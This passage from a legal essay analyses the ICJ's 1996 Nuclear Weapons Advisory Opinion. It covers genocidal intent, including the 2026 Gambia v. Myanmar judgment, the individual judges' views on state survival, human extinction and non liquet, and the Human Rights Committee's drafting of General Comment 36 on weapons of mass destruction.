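The Court replied that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant if using nuclear weapons "did indeed entail the element of intent, towards a group as such". It added that one could reach that conclusion only after considering the circumstances of each case.

The ICJ's opinion leaves open whether using nuclear weapons is genocide. Because the circumstances must be examined, ignoring the weapons' known effects does not automatically prove genocidal intent. But the judges did not call such disregard irrelevant, so a court could still treat it as one piece of evidence among others.

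Intent is a fact about what particular people wanted when they made a particular decision. The Court had said it would not write scenarios, so it had no decision to examine and could hardly have found intent. It may also have been cautious because Bosnia had a genocide case pending before it. Three days after the nuclear opinion, the Court confirmed its jurisdiction over that case.

Paragraph 26 also differs from the passage on the right to life just before it, where the Court said that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war violates that right. The Court said nothing similar about genocide, so a state could not assume that a strike was not genocide because it was lawful as an act of war. The Court did not take the subject further. In paragraph 34 it identified the rules on the use of force and the law of armed conflict as the most directly relevant law, and none of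 its six replies mentions genocide.

### The objections of Judges Weeramantry and Koroma

In his dissenting opinion, Judge Weeramantry called the Court's treatment of genocide inadequate. He reasoned that anyone who uses a nuclear weapon knows it can wipe out whole populations, and he cited World Health Organization estimates that a nuclear war might kill a billion people. The words "as such" are usually read to mean that the perpetrator must target a group because it is that group, and not destroy it incidentally while doing something else. Weeramantry answered that a weapon able to kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people undoubtedly targets the national group of the state it is directed at.

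He was right that the inhabitants of an enemy city can be part of a national group, and that Article II protects parts of groups. But he inferred the aim of the attack from its effect. By that reasoning, any sufficiently deadly attack on a foreign country, including conventional bombing, would target its national group, and the words "with intent" and "as such" would add almost nothing to the list of acts. The billion deaths he cited would also include many of the attacker's own people, whom it presumably does not want to destroy.

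Weeramantry's argument works better for a state that plans to destroy cities in retaliation. Such a state intends to kill the inhabitants because they belong to the enemy nation. The Court later held, in 2007, that choosing victims because they belong to a group is not enough for genocide, since the perpetrator must also intend to destroy the group in whole or in part. A plan to kill most of an enemy's urban population could meet that requirement. Paragraph 26 of the 1996 opinion allows for such a finding, so Weeramantry and the Court differ little on this kind of attack.

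Judge Koroma started from the purpose of the Genocide Convention, which the Court had said in 1951 was to condemn the denial of the right of entire human groups to exist. In his view, the Court could not calmly accept the killing of thousands or millions of civilians and conclude that it was not genocide because the attacker had not shown an intention to kill so many. He thought the number of victims mattered under the Convention, and that wiping out a population could tend towards genocide if the attacker could have foreseen the consequences. He also hoped saying so might discourage states from using nuclear weapons.

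The Convention's text supports Koroma less than its purpose does. Article II sets no number of victims, and Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that genocide does not in principle require any killing. The number of victims therefore cannot replace intent, although it can be evidence of it. Koroma's test of what an attacker "could have foreseen" measures carelessness, while Article II requires intent to destroy. A court can use a treaty's purpose to choose between two possible meanings of a word, but Koroma's test would in effect remove "intent" from the definition.

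### How the Court has inferred intent since 1996

Governments rarely write down a plan to destroy a people, so courts usually have to infer intent from what a government's forces did. The Court has since decided three cases in which one state accused another of genocide: Bosnia's against Serbia in 2007, Croatia's against Serbia in 2015 and The Gambia's against Myanmar in November 2026.

In the Bosnian case, the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence. Without convincing proof of a general plan, they would accept a pattern of conduct as proof of genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. In the Croatian case, they asked whether such intent was "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Martin recounts that the evidence met the standard only for Srebrenica in the Bosnian case and not at all in the Croatian one. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men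 and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent that genocide, but not for committing it.

Croatia listed 17 factors that it said revealed genocidal intent. According to Lizaveta Tarasevich in EJIL: Talk!'s *Awful but Lawful?* (2026), one of those the Court considered most important was the allegation that attacks had caused casualties and damage "far in excess of what was justified by military necessity". Another passage in the judgment helps states that aim at military targets. Serbia had complained about Croatian shelling of towns, and the Court answered that "killing" in Article II means causing death intentionally, so civilian deaths do not count as killing members of a group if the attack aims only at military targets and does not cause those deaths deliberately.

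On 19 November 2026 the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court had never before found a state to have committed genocide. The judgment cannot be appealed, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explained before the ruling.

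The case concerned the Myanmar military's "clearance operations" in Rakhine State in 2017. According to an unofficial guide, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted that at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh and attackers wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. Myanmar said it was fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that those attacks happened, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

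In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges grouped the evidence of intent under four headings:

- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement
- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and victims, and the resettlement of other communities on the cleared land
- acts that attacked the foundations of the group, namely sexual violence and the targeting of children
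- the systematic nature and scale of the conduct

They then asked whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference, and considered separately whether anything else explained what Myanmar had done.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), also by Milanovic, compares this with the earlier judgments. Milanovic finds one clear departure, on the duty to prevent genocide. The definition of genocidal intent is essentially the same, though a little looser, and the standard of proof remains high. But the Court clarified that a perpetrator may have several compatible aims, so genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, gives forced displacement and collective punishment as examples of aims that do not by themselves rule out genocide. A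 court has to ask whether the evidence supports the other explanation and whether that explanation excludes an intent to destroy the group.

The six dissenters accepted that distinction but disagreed with the majority about the evidence. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the conduct. They also accused the majority of stating the old standard but applying it more flexibly. Milanovic thinks that description is partly true, but considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and doubt that it will necessarily strengthen the Convention.

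### The same strike under two different orders

Suppose a government's staff warns it that firing a nuclear missile at an enemy capital will kill two million inhabitants. The government fires the missile anyway, to destroy a command centre beneath the city.

The two million people in the capital belong to a national group and would very probably be a substantial part of it. It is uncertain whether the government has "killed" them in the sense of Article II. It did not aim at them, but it is difficult to call two million predicted deaths accidental, and the passage on shelling in the Croatian judgment does not clearly settle whether killing is intentional when an attacker is certain that civilians will die. Even if it is, the prosecution still has to show intent to destroy the group. The government could reasonably have launched the strike to destroy the command centre, and on this evidence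 the strike does not imply any wish to destroy the enemy nation. The attack is therefore not genocide, though it would very probably break the rules that protect civilians.

Now suppose that the missile, the city and the forecast are the same, but the order is to eliminate the inhabitants because they belong to the enemy nation. This strike is genocide, because the government wants the deaths in order to destroy part of the group. It would still be genocide if the government also hoped to hit the command centre, since the two aims are compatible. If the order survives, nobody needs to infer the intent from a pattern of conduct.

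One way to tell the orders apart is to imagine that the inhabitants had all left the night before. The government that wanted to destroy the command centre would still have succeeded, but the one that wanted to kill the population would have failed.

Real evidence is rarely this clear. The government might claim that it was aiming at the command centre when it knew that the enemy had already abandoned it, or that a much smaller weapon would have been enough. Its leaders might have spent months calling for the enemy people to disappear. Each of these facts would make the military explanation less believable. The parties alleging genocide used claims of excessive damage in the Croatian case and hate speech in the Myanmar case for the same purpose.

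A government might also order the deaths of the inhabitants to punish the enemy or force a surrender. That order would clearly violate humanitarian law, but whether it would be genocide is disputable. The government's lawyers could cite the six dissenters, who treated collective punishment as a reasonable alternative to genocidal intent. Opposing lawyers could answer that a government that destroys part of a nation to make the rest surrender still intends to destroy that part.

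### Whether the 1996 argument would do better today

The original argument would probably fail again. The Court still requires fully conclusive evidence, and an attacker's disregard for a weapon's known effects does not make genocidal intent the only reasonable explanation. Of the four kinds of evidence in the Myanmar judgment, the 1996 argument includes only the scale of the killing. It lacks evidence of discriminatory laws, public statements or the choice of victims, because the states were arguing about nuclear weapons in general rather than an actual attacker.

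The violence in the Myanmar case was also different in kind from a missile strike. Most of it was against people already in the military's power, as Milanovic observes in the second part of the *EJIL: Talk!* analysis. Killing captives is hard to explain on military grounds, whereas a government that launches a missile at a city can usually name a target there.

A charge of genocide over one particular nuclear attack would be more likely to succeed now than in 1996. The attacker could not defeat it merely by showing that it also had a military aim. Complying with humanitarian law would not be a complete defence either. Milanovic reports that the Court has now confirmed that a killing can count under Article II even if humanitarian law permitted it, although compliance may still be relevant to what the attacker intended. Pleading self-defence would also not be enough, because a state can intend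 to destroy the enemy's people while defending itself.

How much easier such a charge has become depends on whether the Court keeps the majority's flexible approach to evidence. The result in the Myanmar case would have been reversed if two judges had voted differently, and Milanovic notes that the Court's changing membership matters for pending genocide cases, including the litigation over Gaza. The majority's approach would mainly help someone who had the orders, speeches and targeting records from an actual strike. It does not turn the 1996 argument into a general rule about nuclear weapons.

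An actor who foresees that everyone will die, but does not seek to destroy any group, falls outside the definition of genocide, because even certain foresight is not the intent that Article II requires. The actor's real aim will usually provide another reasonable explanation for the conduct. The words "as such" are a further obstacle, because a disaster that kills people of every nation and religion does not single out any group, and humanity as a whole is not one of the Convention's protected groups. The result would be different if the actor wanted to destroy one people and accepted everyone else's deaths as a consequence, because genocidal intent towards a single group is enough. Without such an aim, any legal responsibility for knowingly causing human extinction would have to come from rules that do not require intent to destroy a group.

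## What individual judges said about the survival of humanity

All fourteen judges who took part in the 1996 opinion also wrote individual statements. The law journal article *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* treats this as a sign of how much the case mattered to them. The statements contain the most direct discussion of human extinction in the case, but they are not rulings, and a later court would follow one only if its reasoning persuaded them. The Court's joint text describes the danger in paragraph 35 and then turns to the rules on force and warfare. In their own statements, several judges asked the more basic question of whether a state could have any right to put humanity's existence at risk.

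### A right to annihilate mankind

In his dissenting opinion, Judge Shahabuddeen (1996) argued that no state could have such a right. He quoted the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought that laws rest on "the effort to preserve civilization". In his own view, the ultimate purpose of any legal system, including international law, is to preserve the human species and its civilization. The drafters of the UN Charter assumed, without writing it down, that mankind would continue, and he considered this assumption fundamental. If everyone died, there would be no states, and so no rights or obligations between them.

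The *Lotus* dictum was an obstacle to this argument. If states may do whatever international law does not forbid, and no rule specifically bans nuclear weapons, a state seems to have a right to use weapons that could end civilization. Shahabuddeen compared this result to a story in Herodotus, in which King Cambyses of Persia asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but they found one that allowed the king to do as he pleased.

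He described four ways in which the Court could have avoided that result:

- An act that could lead to extinction would destroy neutral states, which have attacked nobody. Self-defence cannot justify this, so Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the act.
- The Charter assumes that civilization and mankind will continue, so it prohibits any act that would defeat the assumption.
- The freedom that *Lotus* leaves to states does not cover acts that by their nature nobody can have a right to do, such as destroying the basis on which all states exist.
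- *Lotus* concerned a collision at sea and does not govern acts that could end civilization. A state needs positive authorization for those.

The two arguments from the Charter are consistent with the *Lotus* dictum because they supply the missing prohibition. They depend on reading a great deal into what the drafters left unsaid. States signed the Charter in June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, when nobody had reason to write a rule about extinction.

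Shahabuddeen's argument about the nature of rights is that no rule has to take away a right to annihilate mankind, because "a State can have no such right to begin with". In the *Lotus* judgment, the Permanent Court had described international law as regulating relations between "co-existing independent communities". Shahabuddeen inferred that each state is sovereign alongside other sovereign states, whose existence limits what it may do. A right to annihilate mankind would include a right to abolish all the other states, along with the system that makes any state sovereign.

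Shahabuddeen gave the most space to the argument that states need authorization to use nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the community of states would have survived whichever way the judges had decided the *Lotus* case in 1927. Since then, the UN Charter had restricted the use of force, states had become more dependent on one another, and a few of them had gained the power to destroy everyone. He did not reject the *Lotus* dictum in general, but said it should not apply to an act that could destroy the community of states. The Charter presupposes the survival of mankind, he argued, so it could hardly authorize such an act.

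The majority disagreed with Shahabuddeen about authorization, since it held that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. But the practice it cited concerned weapons such as poison gas, and nobody had shown that states thought those could end civilization. Shahabuddeen was proposing a separate rule for weapons that could, and the Court did not explain why the ordinary rule should extend to them.

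### Future generations and illegality in every circumstance

Shahabuddeen also thought the law of war rested on an unstated premise that a weapon's effects are limited in space and time. Nuclear fallout can injure people born long after the fighting ends. He described this as "war being waged by a present generation on future ones", with whom the attacker's descendants might well be at peace.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* covers these effects at length, beginning with damage to the environment and the ecosystem. Weeramantry concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances. He relied mostly on humanitarian law, reasoning that nuclear weapons cause needless suffering, do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and harm people in neutral countries. In his view, a state acting in self-defence must obey the rules against these harms even when its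 survival is threatened.

Unlike the majority, Weeramantry also held that future generations already had rights under international law, through treaties and general principles, and that the Court should protect those rights. He pointed out that plutonium-239, a by-product of nuclear explosions, has a half-life of more than twenty thousand years.

The rights of future generations apply more clearly to contamination than to extinction. A child born with a genetic defect caused by fallout has been injured, but if humanity dies out, nobody is born to be injured. Weeramantry addressed extinction with a separate argument, that every legal rule presupposes that the community it serves will continue. He cited the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that social rules are for people who mean to go on living and not for a suicide club. This argument resembles Shahabuddeen's starting point, although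 Weeramantry had already reached his conclusion from the law of war.

### Whether the survival of a state comes first

Reply E left open whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its own survival is at stake. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996), Koroma objected that the General Assembly had asked about the legality of a weapon, not about the survival of states. He called "State survival" a concept the Court had invented, and thought the Court had made it an exception to both the Charter's rules on force and humanitarian law.

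A state's right of self-defence exists within the law and has conditions. Koroma feared that reply E would let each state decide for itself when its survival was at stake and what it could do about it. States had once used a claimed right of "self-preservation" as a pretext for violating the sovereignty of others. The Nuremberg tribunal rejected the claim that every state is the final judge of its own self-defence. Koroma wrote that leaving the question open confirmed that a state "can wipe out the rest of humanity" in order to survive.

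Koroma overstated what the Court did, because declining to call an act unlawful is not the same as permitting it. His point about the practical effect is stronger, because a government that believes it is about to be destroyed will decide before any court can review the decision, and reply E gives that government no clear rule to apply.

Koroma held that the characteristics of nuclear weapons made them unlawful in all circumstances. He relied heavily on evidence from Japan, where the two bombs killed about 140,000 of the 350,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 of the 240,000 in Nagasaki by the end of 1945. This is strong evidence about attacks on cities, but it does not settle the British example of a low-yield weapon used against warships. That use would have to be unlawful for other reasons, such as fallout or the risk of escalation.

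The President of the Court, whose casting vote carried reply E, was closer to the dissenters than his vote suggests. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) called a state's right to survival fundamental and compared it to natural law, but he did not think a state fighting for survival could exempt itself from the basic rules of humanitarian law. He described nuclear war and humanitarian law as apparently "mutually exclusive".

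Bedjaoui also thought it "quite foolhardy" to put, without hesitation, the survival of a state above all other considerations, and in particular above the survival of mankind. Terror and escalation are so closely linked in nuclear war, he wrote, that a state using these weapons to save itself risks endangering all mankind. He still voted for reply E because he believed the law was in transition. In his view, an old rule was defunct, its successor did not yet exist, and the Court could not declare a rule that states had not finished making.

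Bedjaoui's words "without hesitation" stop short of a rule that human survival always prevails. He also accepted that fundamental principles could conflict without either overriding the other. His declaration supports giving great weight to the danger of extinction, but not the stronger claim that international law already ranks the survival of humanity above everything else.

### Deterrence and the practice of states

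*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, by contrast, describes a "titanic tension between State practice and legal principle". States had possessed nuclear weapons and relied on deterrence for fifty years. Schwebel wrote that this practice did not rule out the legality of using such weapons in certain circumstances, and to that extent supported it. He warned against confusing "the international law we have with the international law we need".

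Schwebel's main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them against coalition forces. Schwebel argued that Iraq may have held back because it understood an American warning as a nuclear threat. If so, the threat prevented a grave violation of the law of war, and it would be odd to call such a threat unlawful in all circumstances.

Schwebel thought that no state could lawfully use nuclear weapons on a scale that might kill many millions of people and make much of the earth uninhabitable. But he thought it could well be lawful to use a nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to fire nuclear missiles. Shahabuddeen agreed with him about all-out nuclear war but not about smaller uses.

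In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins (1996) also argued that state practice was relevant to what humanitarian law means, as well as to the right of self-defence. Many states had relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection or asked nuclear powers for assurances, and nothing they said suggested that they were knowingly breaking humanitarian law. She reasoned that they presumably believed that using nuclear weapons in an extreme emergency might comply with it.

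Two judges who voted for reply E denied that deterrence had this legal significance. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of their declarations, Judge Shi regarded deterrence as a policy of certain states, which a court should not consider when determining the law. He said the states that relied on it were powerful but few, and that giving their conduct extra weight would conflict with the equality of states. Judge Ferrari Bravo thought that the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, contained a solemn undertaking to eliminate nuclear weapons. In his view, the Cold War stopped the prohibition from developing but did not abolish it.

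Shahabuddeen argued that state practice since 1945 had not changed the law, whatever the law was when the nuclear age began. If it already forbade effects like those of nuclear weapons, the opposition of most non-nuclear states had since prevented any new custom permitting them. If it did not, the opposition of the nuclear powers and their allies had prevented any new ban. He thought the law of 1945 did forbid such effects.

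Judge Shahabuddeen had a good reply to the argument that the nuclear powers' special interests gave them a veto over any new rule of customary law. He answered that a weapon able to destroy every state affects every state equally, whoever owns it.

Deterrence is nevertheless strong evidence against a specific ban in customary law, and the majority used it that way. It is weaker evidence that a nuclear attack would be lawful, because the practice consisted of building the weapons, deploying them and making conditional threats, not firing them. It is also little evidence of a right to endanger humanity, because governments that relied on deterrence usually defended it as a way to prevent nuclear war.

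### Self-defence as a competing right

Judges Guillaume and Fleischhauer began with the position of a state facing destruction. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Guillaume argued that no treaty or custom can detract from the natural right of self-defence, so international law cannot deprive a state of nuclear weapons if they are its last means of survival. He thought the Court had implicitly accepted this in reply E, because it found that the law gave states no guidance in that situation, and sovereign states remain free to act where the law provides none.

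Fleischhauer considered humanitarian law and self-defence equal in rank. A complete ban on nuclear weapons would put humanitarian law first, while an unlimited right to use them would put self-defence first. He proposed a "smallest common denominator" between the two. A state could use nuclear weapons as a last resort if an attacker had used nuclear, chemical or biological weapons against it, or otherwise threatened its existence. It would still have to satisfy every condition of self-defence, including proportionality, so the room for lawful use would be extremely small. He voted for reply E but thought the Court should have said this openly.

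This position is appealing because it does not ask a state to accept its own destruction. Shahabuddeen acknowledged the argument that no legal system obliges its subjects to commit suicide, but he objected that the exception would defeat the rule. Necessity and proportionality already limit any lawful nuclear strike to a state's extreme emergencies. If humanitarian law does not apply in those emergencies, it does not apply to nuclear weapons in the main situation where anyone claims a right to use them. The nuclear powers had accepted that humanitarian law always applies.

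Fleischhauer's compromise also balances only the interests of the attacker and its victim. A nuclear war could kill people in countries that had no part in the conflict. The victim's right to self-defence does not obviously include a right to kill those people, which was the point of Shahabuddeen's argument about neutral states.

### The charge that the Court refused to decide

Lawyers call a finding that the law gives no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Higgins accused the Court of making one in reply E and wrote that the concept had no place in the Court's case law. The Court had sometimes declined to answer questions for reasons of propriety or procedure, but not because the law was deficient. According to *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (2008), it might have seemed before 1996 that only academics still had reason to argue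 about whether international law is complete.

Higgins found the Court inconsistent because it had dismissed complaints that the question was too vague, but then pleaded uncertainty on the main issue. She also thought it had left out the legal reasoning, because it listed the principles of humanitarian law and then concluded that nuclear weapons were "scarcely reconcilable" with them without applying the principles one by one.

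Higgins explained that the ban on unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers, requires weighing the suffering against the military need. Similarly, a state may not attack even a military target if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive in relation to the military gain. She thought a nuclear strike with massive civilian casualties could meet this test only if the gain concerned the survival of the state or the prevention of vast suffering among its own people, and only if there was no other way to destroy the target. A nuclear weapon that could not be directed at a military target alone would be unlawful whatever the military gain.

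Higgins replied that judges exist to resolve conflicts between principles like the one Bedjaoui described. International law forbids force but permits it in self-defence, for example, and courts decide in each case which rule applies. She added that the Court had gone further than the nuclear powers had asked. It had found nuclear use generally unlawful but had not decided whether it was unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. This left open the possibility that an attack could break humanitarian law and still be lawful, which no nuclear power had claimed.

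Shahabuddeen tried to show that a *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no answer, was logically impossible here. Either a state may act unless a rule prohibits it, or it may act only if a rule authorizes it. If international law contained no rule on nuclear weapons, their use would be lawful on the first principle and unlawful on the second, so there would be an answer either way. His argument works only if the Court can say which principle applies, and the Court had avoided choosing between them.

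Judge Vereshchetin defended the majority in his declaration. He thought that a court giving advice, unlike one settling a dispute, must describe the law as it finds it and may not fill the gaps. In his view, nobody could blame the Court for being indecisive if the law was inconclusive. Higgins rejected the distinction, because a judge's job in both kinds of proceedings is to apply broad principles to particular situations. Her criticism is persuasive on humanitarian law, since the Court had the principles before it and did little to apply them. It is less persuasive on the facts, because she agreed that nobody had properly explained when a "clean" or precise nuclear weapon would be essential.

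The judges also disagreed about what a government could conclude from the lack of an answer. Guillaume thought it left states free to act. Bedjaoui said the Court was not "leaving the door ajar" to legality. He wrote that the Permanent Court had given Turkey a green light in the *Lotus* case because it found no reason for a red one, while the Court in 1996 gave no signal either way. Shahabuddeen thought that, despite good intentions, the *Lotus* dictum would turn uncertainty into permission. Bedjaoui's reading fits the text better, because Guillaume's requires the additional premise that states are free to act wherever the law has no rule, and the Court had expressly declined to rest its answer on that premise.

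### Why seven judges voted against reply E

Shahabuddeen regretted that a single vote covered both sentences of reply E, because he agreed with most of the first. The seven judges who voted no had different reasons.

| Judge | View of the first sentence (generally unlawful) | Main reason for voting against reply E |
|---|---|---|
| Shahabuddeen | Agreed, but objected to "generally" | The Court had enough law and facts to decide the case of state survival |
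| Weeramantry | Thought every use unlawful | Reply E left room for an exception |
| Koroma | Agreed, but objected to "generally" | A threat to a state's survival cannot displace humanitarian law |
| Guillaume | Thought lawful use possible only in extreme cases | The Court should have recognized such a case expressly |
| Schwebel | Accepted much of the Court's reasoning | Practice showed that threat or use could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances |
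| Higgins | Rejected "generally" as having no clear legal meaning | The Court left out its reasoning and declined to decide |
| Oda | Did not endorse it | The Court should not have answered the request at all |

The judges who wanted a complete prohibition voted the same way as those who wanted an express exception. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* therefore distinguishes what the judges agreed on from the narrow majority vote, which arguably makes the law look more uncertain than it is.

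The separate opinions confirm the Peace and Health Blog's count of ten judges who considered nuclear use at least generally unlawful. Guillaume could almost be counted as an eleventh, because he also confined lawful use to extreme cases. Higgins should not be counted. She thought states would have very limited prospects of complying with humanitarian law if they used nuclear weapons, but said that this was different from calling the weapons "generally unlawful".

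A separate vote on state survival is harder to predict. Guillaume, Schwebel and Fleischhauer thought a nuclear strike could be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma rejected any such exception. Among those who voted for reply E, Bedjaoui wrote that no state could exempt itself from humanitarian law, and Herczegh, in his declaration, treated the prohibition of weapons of mass destruction as having no exceptions. But reply E left the question open, so the two cannot be counted as votes for a complete ban.

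### Extinction, escalation and small risks

Shahabuddeen's argument about sovereignty is easiest to accept for an act that would almost certainly kill everyone. If each state has an equal right to exist, none can have a right to destroy all the others. Schwebel and the nuclear powers would probably not have disputed this, since none of them claimed a right to destroy humanity. But on this reading, the argument covers only an enormous war and does not rule out most possible uses of nuclear weapons.

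Shahabuddeen meant the sovereignty argument to apply more widely. He wrote that "the operative consideration is the risk of annihilation" and that some risk "inheres in every case". In his view, even a strike on a lone submarine or an isolated desert target might start a chain of events that led to extinction. That factual claim is not true of every conceivable use. In August 1945 the United States had a few atomic bombs and no other state had any, so the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki could not have escalated into a nuclear war that killed everyone. The sovereignty argument therefore does not show that those attacks were illegal, though they may have been for many other reasons.

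The claim is more plausible in a world with several nuclear powers, though the risk would vary greatly with the target and the enemy. Shahabuddeen proposed to judge a weapon by what it can do "in the ordinary course of warfare", even if it would not do so every time. The law often treats dangerous conduct this way. Drunk driving, for example, is illegal although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. But a legislature sets the alcohol limit for drivers, and Shahabuddeen had to find an equivalent limit for nuclear weapons.

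Judge Shahabuddeen read the Martens Clause as making public conscience a legal standard in its own right. On this reading, a court can establish that a weapon carries certain risks and then look to the reaction of states to decide whether the public conscience accepts them. As evidence that it does not, he cited the General Assembly's unanimous resolution of January 1946 and a 1978 disarmament document, adopted by consensus, which described nuclear weapons as a threat to "the very survival of mankind". This is good evidence that the public conscience rejects the danger of nuclear war, but weaker evidence that it rejects a single limited strike, because states that joined in those statements continued to rely on deterrence.

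In Shahabuddeen's argument from humanitarian law, the legality of a weapon depends on more than its physical power. He accepted that biological and chemical weapons might also be able to annihilate mankind, but said the question was whether the international community considered that they could. The material before the Court showed this only for nuclear weapons. Applying this argument to a new technology would require evidence both that the technology could cause extinction and that states regarded the risk as unacceptable. His argument about sovereignty does not mention public conscience and depends on whether an act could destroy all states.

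The argument about sovereignty can also cover a risk that falls well short of certainty. A government that takes a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is deciding for every other state whether to take that gamble, and its own sovereignty gives it no authority to do so. But if any risk at all were enough, the argument would forbid too much, including conventional war between two nuclear powers and keeping missiles on alert, because a war or an accident might escalate. Shahabuddeen did not go that far. He thought that the Non-Proliferation Treaty tolerated the nuclear powers' arsenals as a temporary fact. He also wrote that the risk from using the weapons was present "in sufficient measure", which implies that a smaller risk might not be enough, though he did not say how much is sufficient.

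Some decisions risk extinction whichever way they go. A commander who sinks a submarine with a nuclear depth charge might cause escalation, and one who holds back might allow a large nuclear attack. Neither can work out what to do from the principle that there is no right to annihilate mankind. Higgins had a related doubt about the law as a whole. She wrote that judges must keep "the physical survival of peoples" constantly in view, but she was not sure that declaring every use of nuclear weapons illegal would best protect them.

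If a state needs authorization for acts that could end civilization, uncertainty about the size of the risk counts against the state that wants to act. It would have to show that its strike could not plausibly lead to extinction, whereas under the *Lotus* dictum its opponents would have to find a prohibition. This let Shahabuddeen condemn limited strikes without proving that any one of them would escalate, but the majority rejected this part of his argument most clearly. His reasoning about sovereignty does not depend on a war taking place. But it concerns what a state may claim a right to do itself, and he did not consider whether a state must stop private persons from endangering humanity.

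## General Comment 36 and weapons of mass destruction as a violation of the right to life

In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ relied mainly on the law of war, which it also used to interpret the right to life during armed conflict. The Human Rights Committee instead started from the right to life, first in General Comment 14 in 1984, which deals only with nuclear weapons.

The Committee wrote there that designing, testing, making, possessing and deploying nuclear weapons were among the greatest threats to the right to life. It warned that the weapons could be used through human or mechanical error as well as in war. It declared that their production, testing, possession, deployment and use "should be prohibited and recognized as crimes against humanity", and called on all states, including those outside the Covenant, to rid the world of them. The Committee adopts general comments by consensus.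 The law professor Roger Clark (2018) recounts in *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons* that the Committee's French and Austrian members nearly broke the consensus in 1984.

The words "should be" show that the Committee was asking for new law. If possessing a nuclear weapon had already been a crime against humanity, the Committee would not have needed to ask states to recognize it as one. Solomon Islands cited the comment to the International Court of Justice in the 1996 proceedings, but the Court ignored it.

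### How the Committee replaced the 1984 text

The Committee began work on a new general comment on 14 July 2015, finished a first reading two years later and started a second in October 2017, according to the UN's office in Geneva (UN Geneva, 2018). Clark counted 23 formal comments from states and 107 from non-governmental organizations on the first-reading draft. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, was a rapporteur for the text throughout, so he proposed most of the wording and answered the objections.

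An early draft called the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction "prima facie" (at first sight) incompatible with respect for the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016) reports that on 5 July 2016 Mauro Politi, a member, objected that readers might think some threats or uses could prove compatible on closer examination. Others agreed, and Shany removed the phrase, which would have been the easiest basis for an exception like the one the Court left open in reply E.

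Members disagreed more sharply about possession. Some did not want to retreat from the 1984 text, and Yadh Ben Achour wanted to say that the mere existence of weapons of mass destruction was a crime against humanity. Fabián Salvioli, who was chairing, thought it imprudent to say this about possessing nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty legally allowed the states that had nuclear weapons to keep them. Another member argued that the crime lies in how someone uses a weapon, since people can also commit massacres with conventional arms. The final text does not call possession a crime.

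Shany also opposed calling every use a crime against humanity. He told the meeting that the 1996 opinion had given examples of nuclear use that would not be unlawful, such as where there were no civilian casualties. This is a misreading, because the Court only reported the British argument for limited strikes in paragraph 91 and declined to say whether it was valid in paragraph 94.

Shany's conclusion does not depend on the mistake. The Court had not found every use unlawful, so nobody could cite it to show that every use was a crime. But the mistake would matter if a government quoted the summary record as evidence that the Committee meant to allow for limited strikes. The Committee never adopted Shany's examples, and it had just agreed to delete "prima facie".

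A week later the Committee weakened the draft's wording on international crime. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), the draft had said that threat or use "would in principle constitute" such a crime, and Shany changed this to "may amount to". The members also put "threat" in square brackets to mark it as unsettled, because they doubted that a threat alone could be a crime against humanity. The brackets were later removed.

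On 5 April 2018 Committee members added references to acquiring, transferring and selling these weapons, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018) reports. Some also wanted to cover accidental use, as the 1984 text had. Yuji Iwasawa, then the chair and later a judge of the Court, warned them to interpret existing law and not create new obligations. The Committee adopted the comment on 30 October 2018, according to disarmament campaigner Alyn Ware's *The Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons Violates the Right to Life*.

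The passage on weapons of mass destruction is paragraph 66. It differs from both earlier texts.

| Subject | General Comment 14 (1984) | The 1996 opinion | General Comment 36 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Should become a crime against humanity | Generally unlawful, but undecided when a state's survival is at stake | Incompatible with respect for the right to life; may be a crime |
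| Threatening to use them | Not among the acts listed | Unlawful if the use itself would be | Treated like use |
| Developing and keeping them | Should become crimes against humanity | No general ruling | States must refrain and must destroy stockpiles, "in accordance with their international obligations" |
| Accidental use | Named as a danger | No ruling | States must take adequate measures of protection |
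| Disarmament | All states should act, alone and by agreement | States must negotiate and conclude | States must respect their obligations to negotiate |

### Why threat and use are "incompatible" with the right to life

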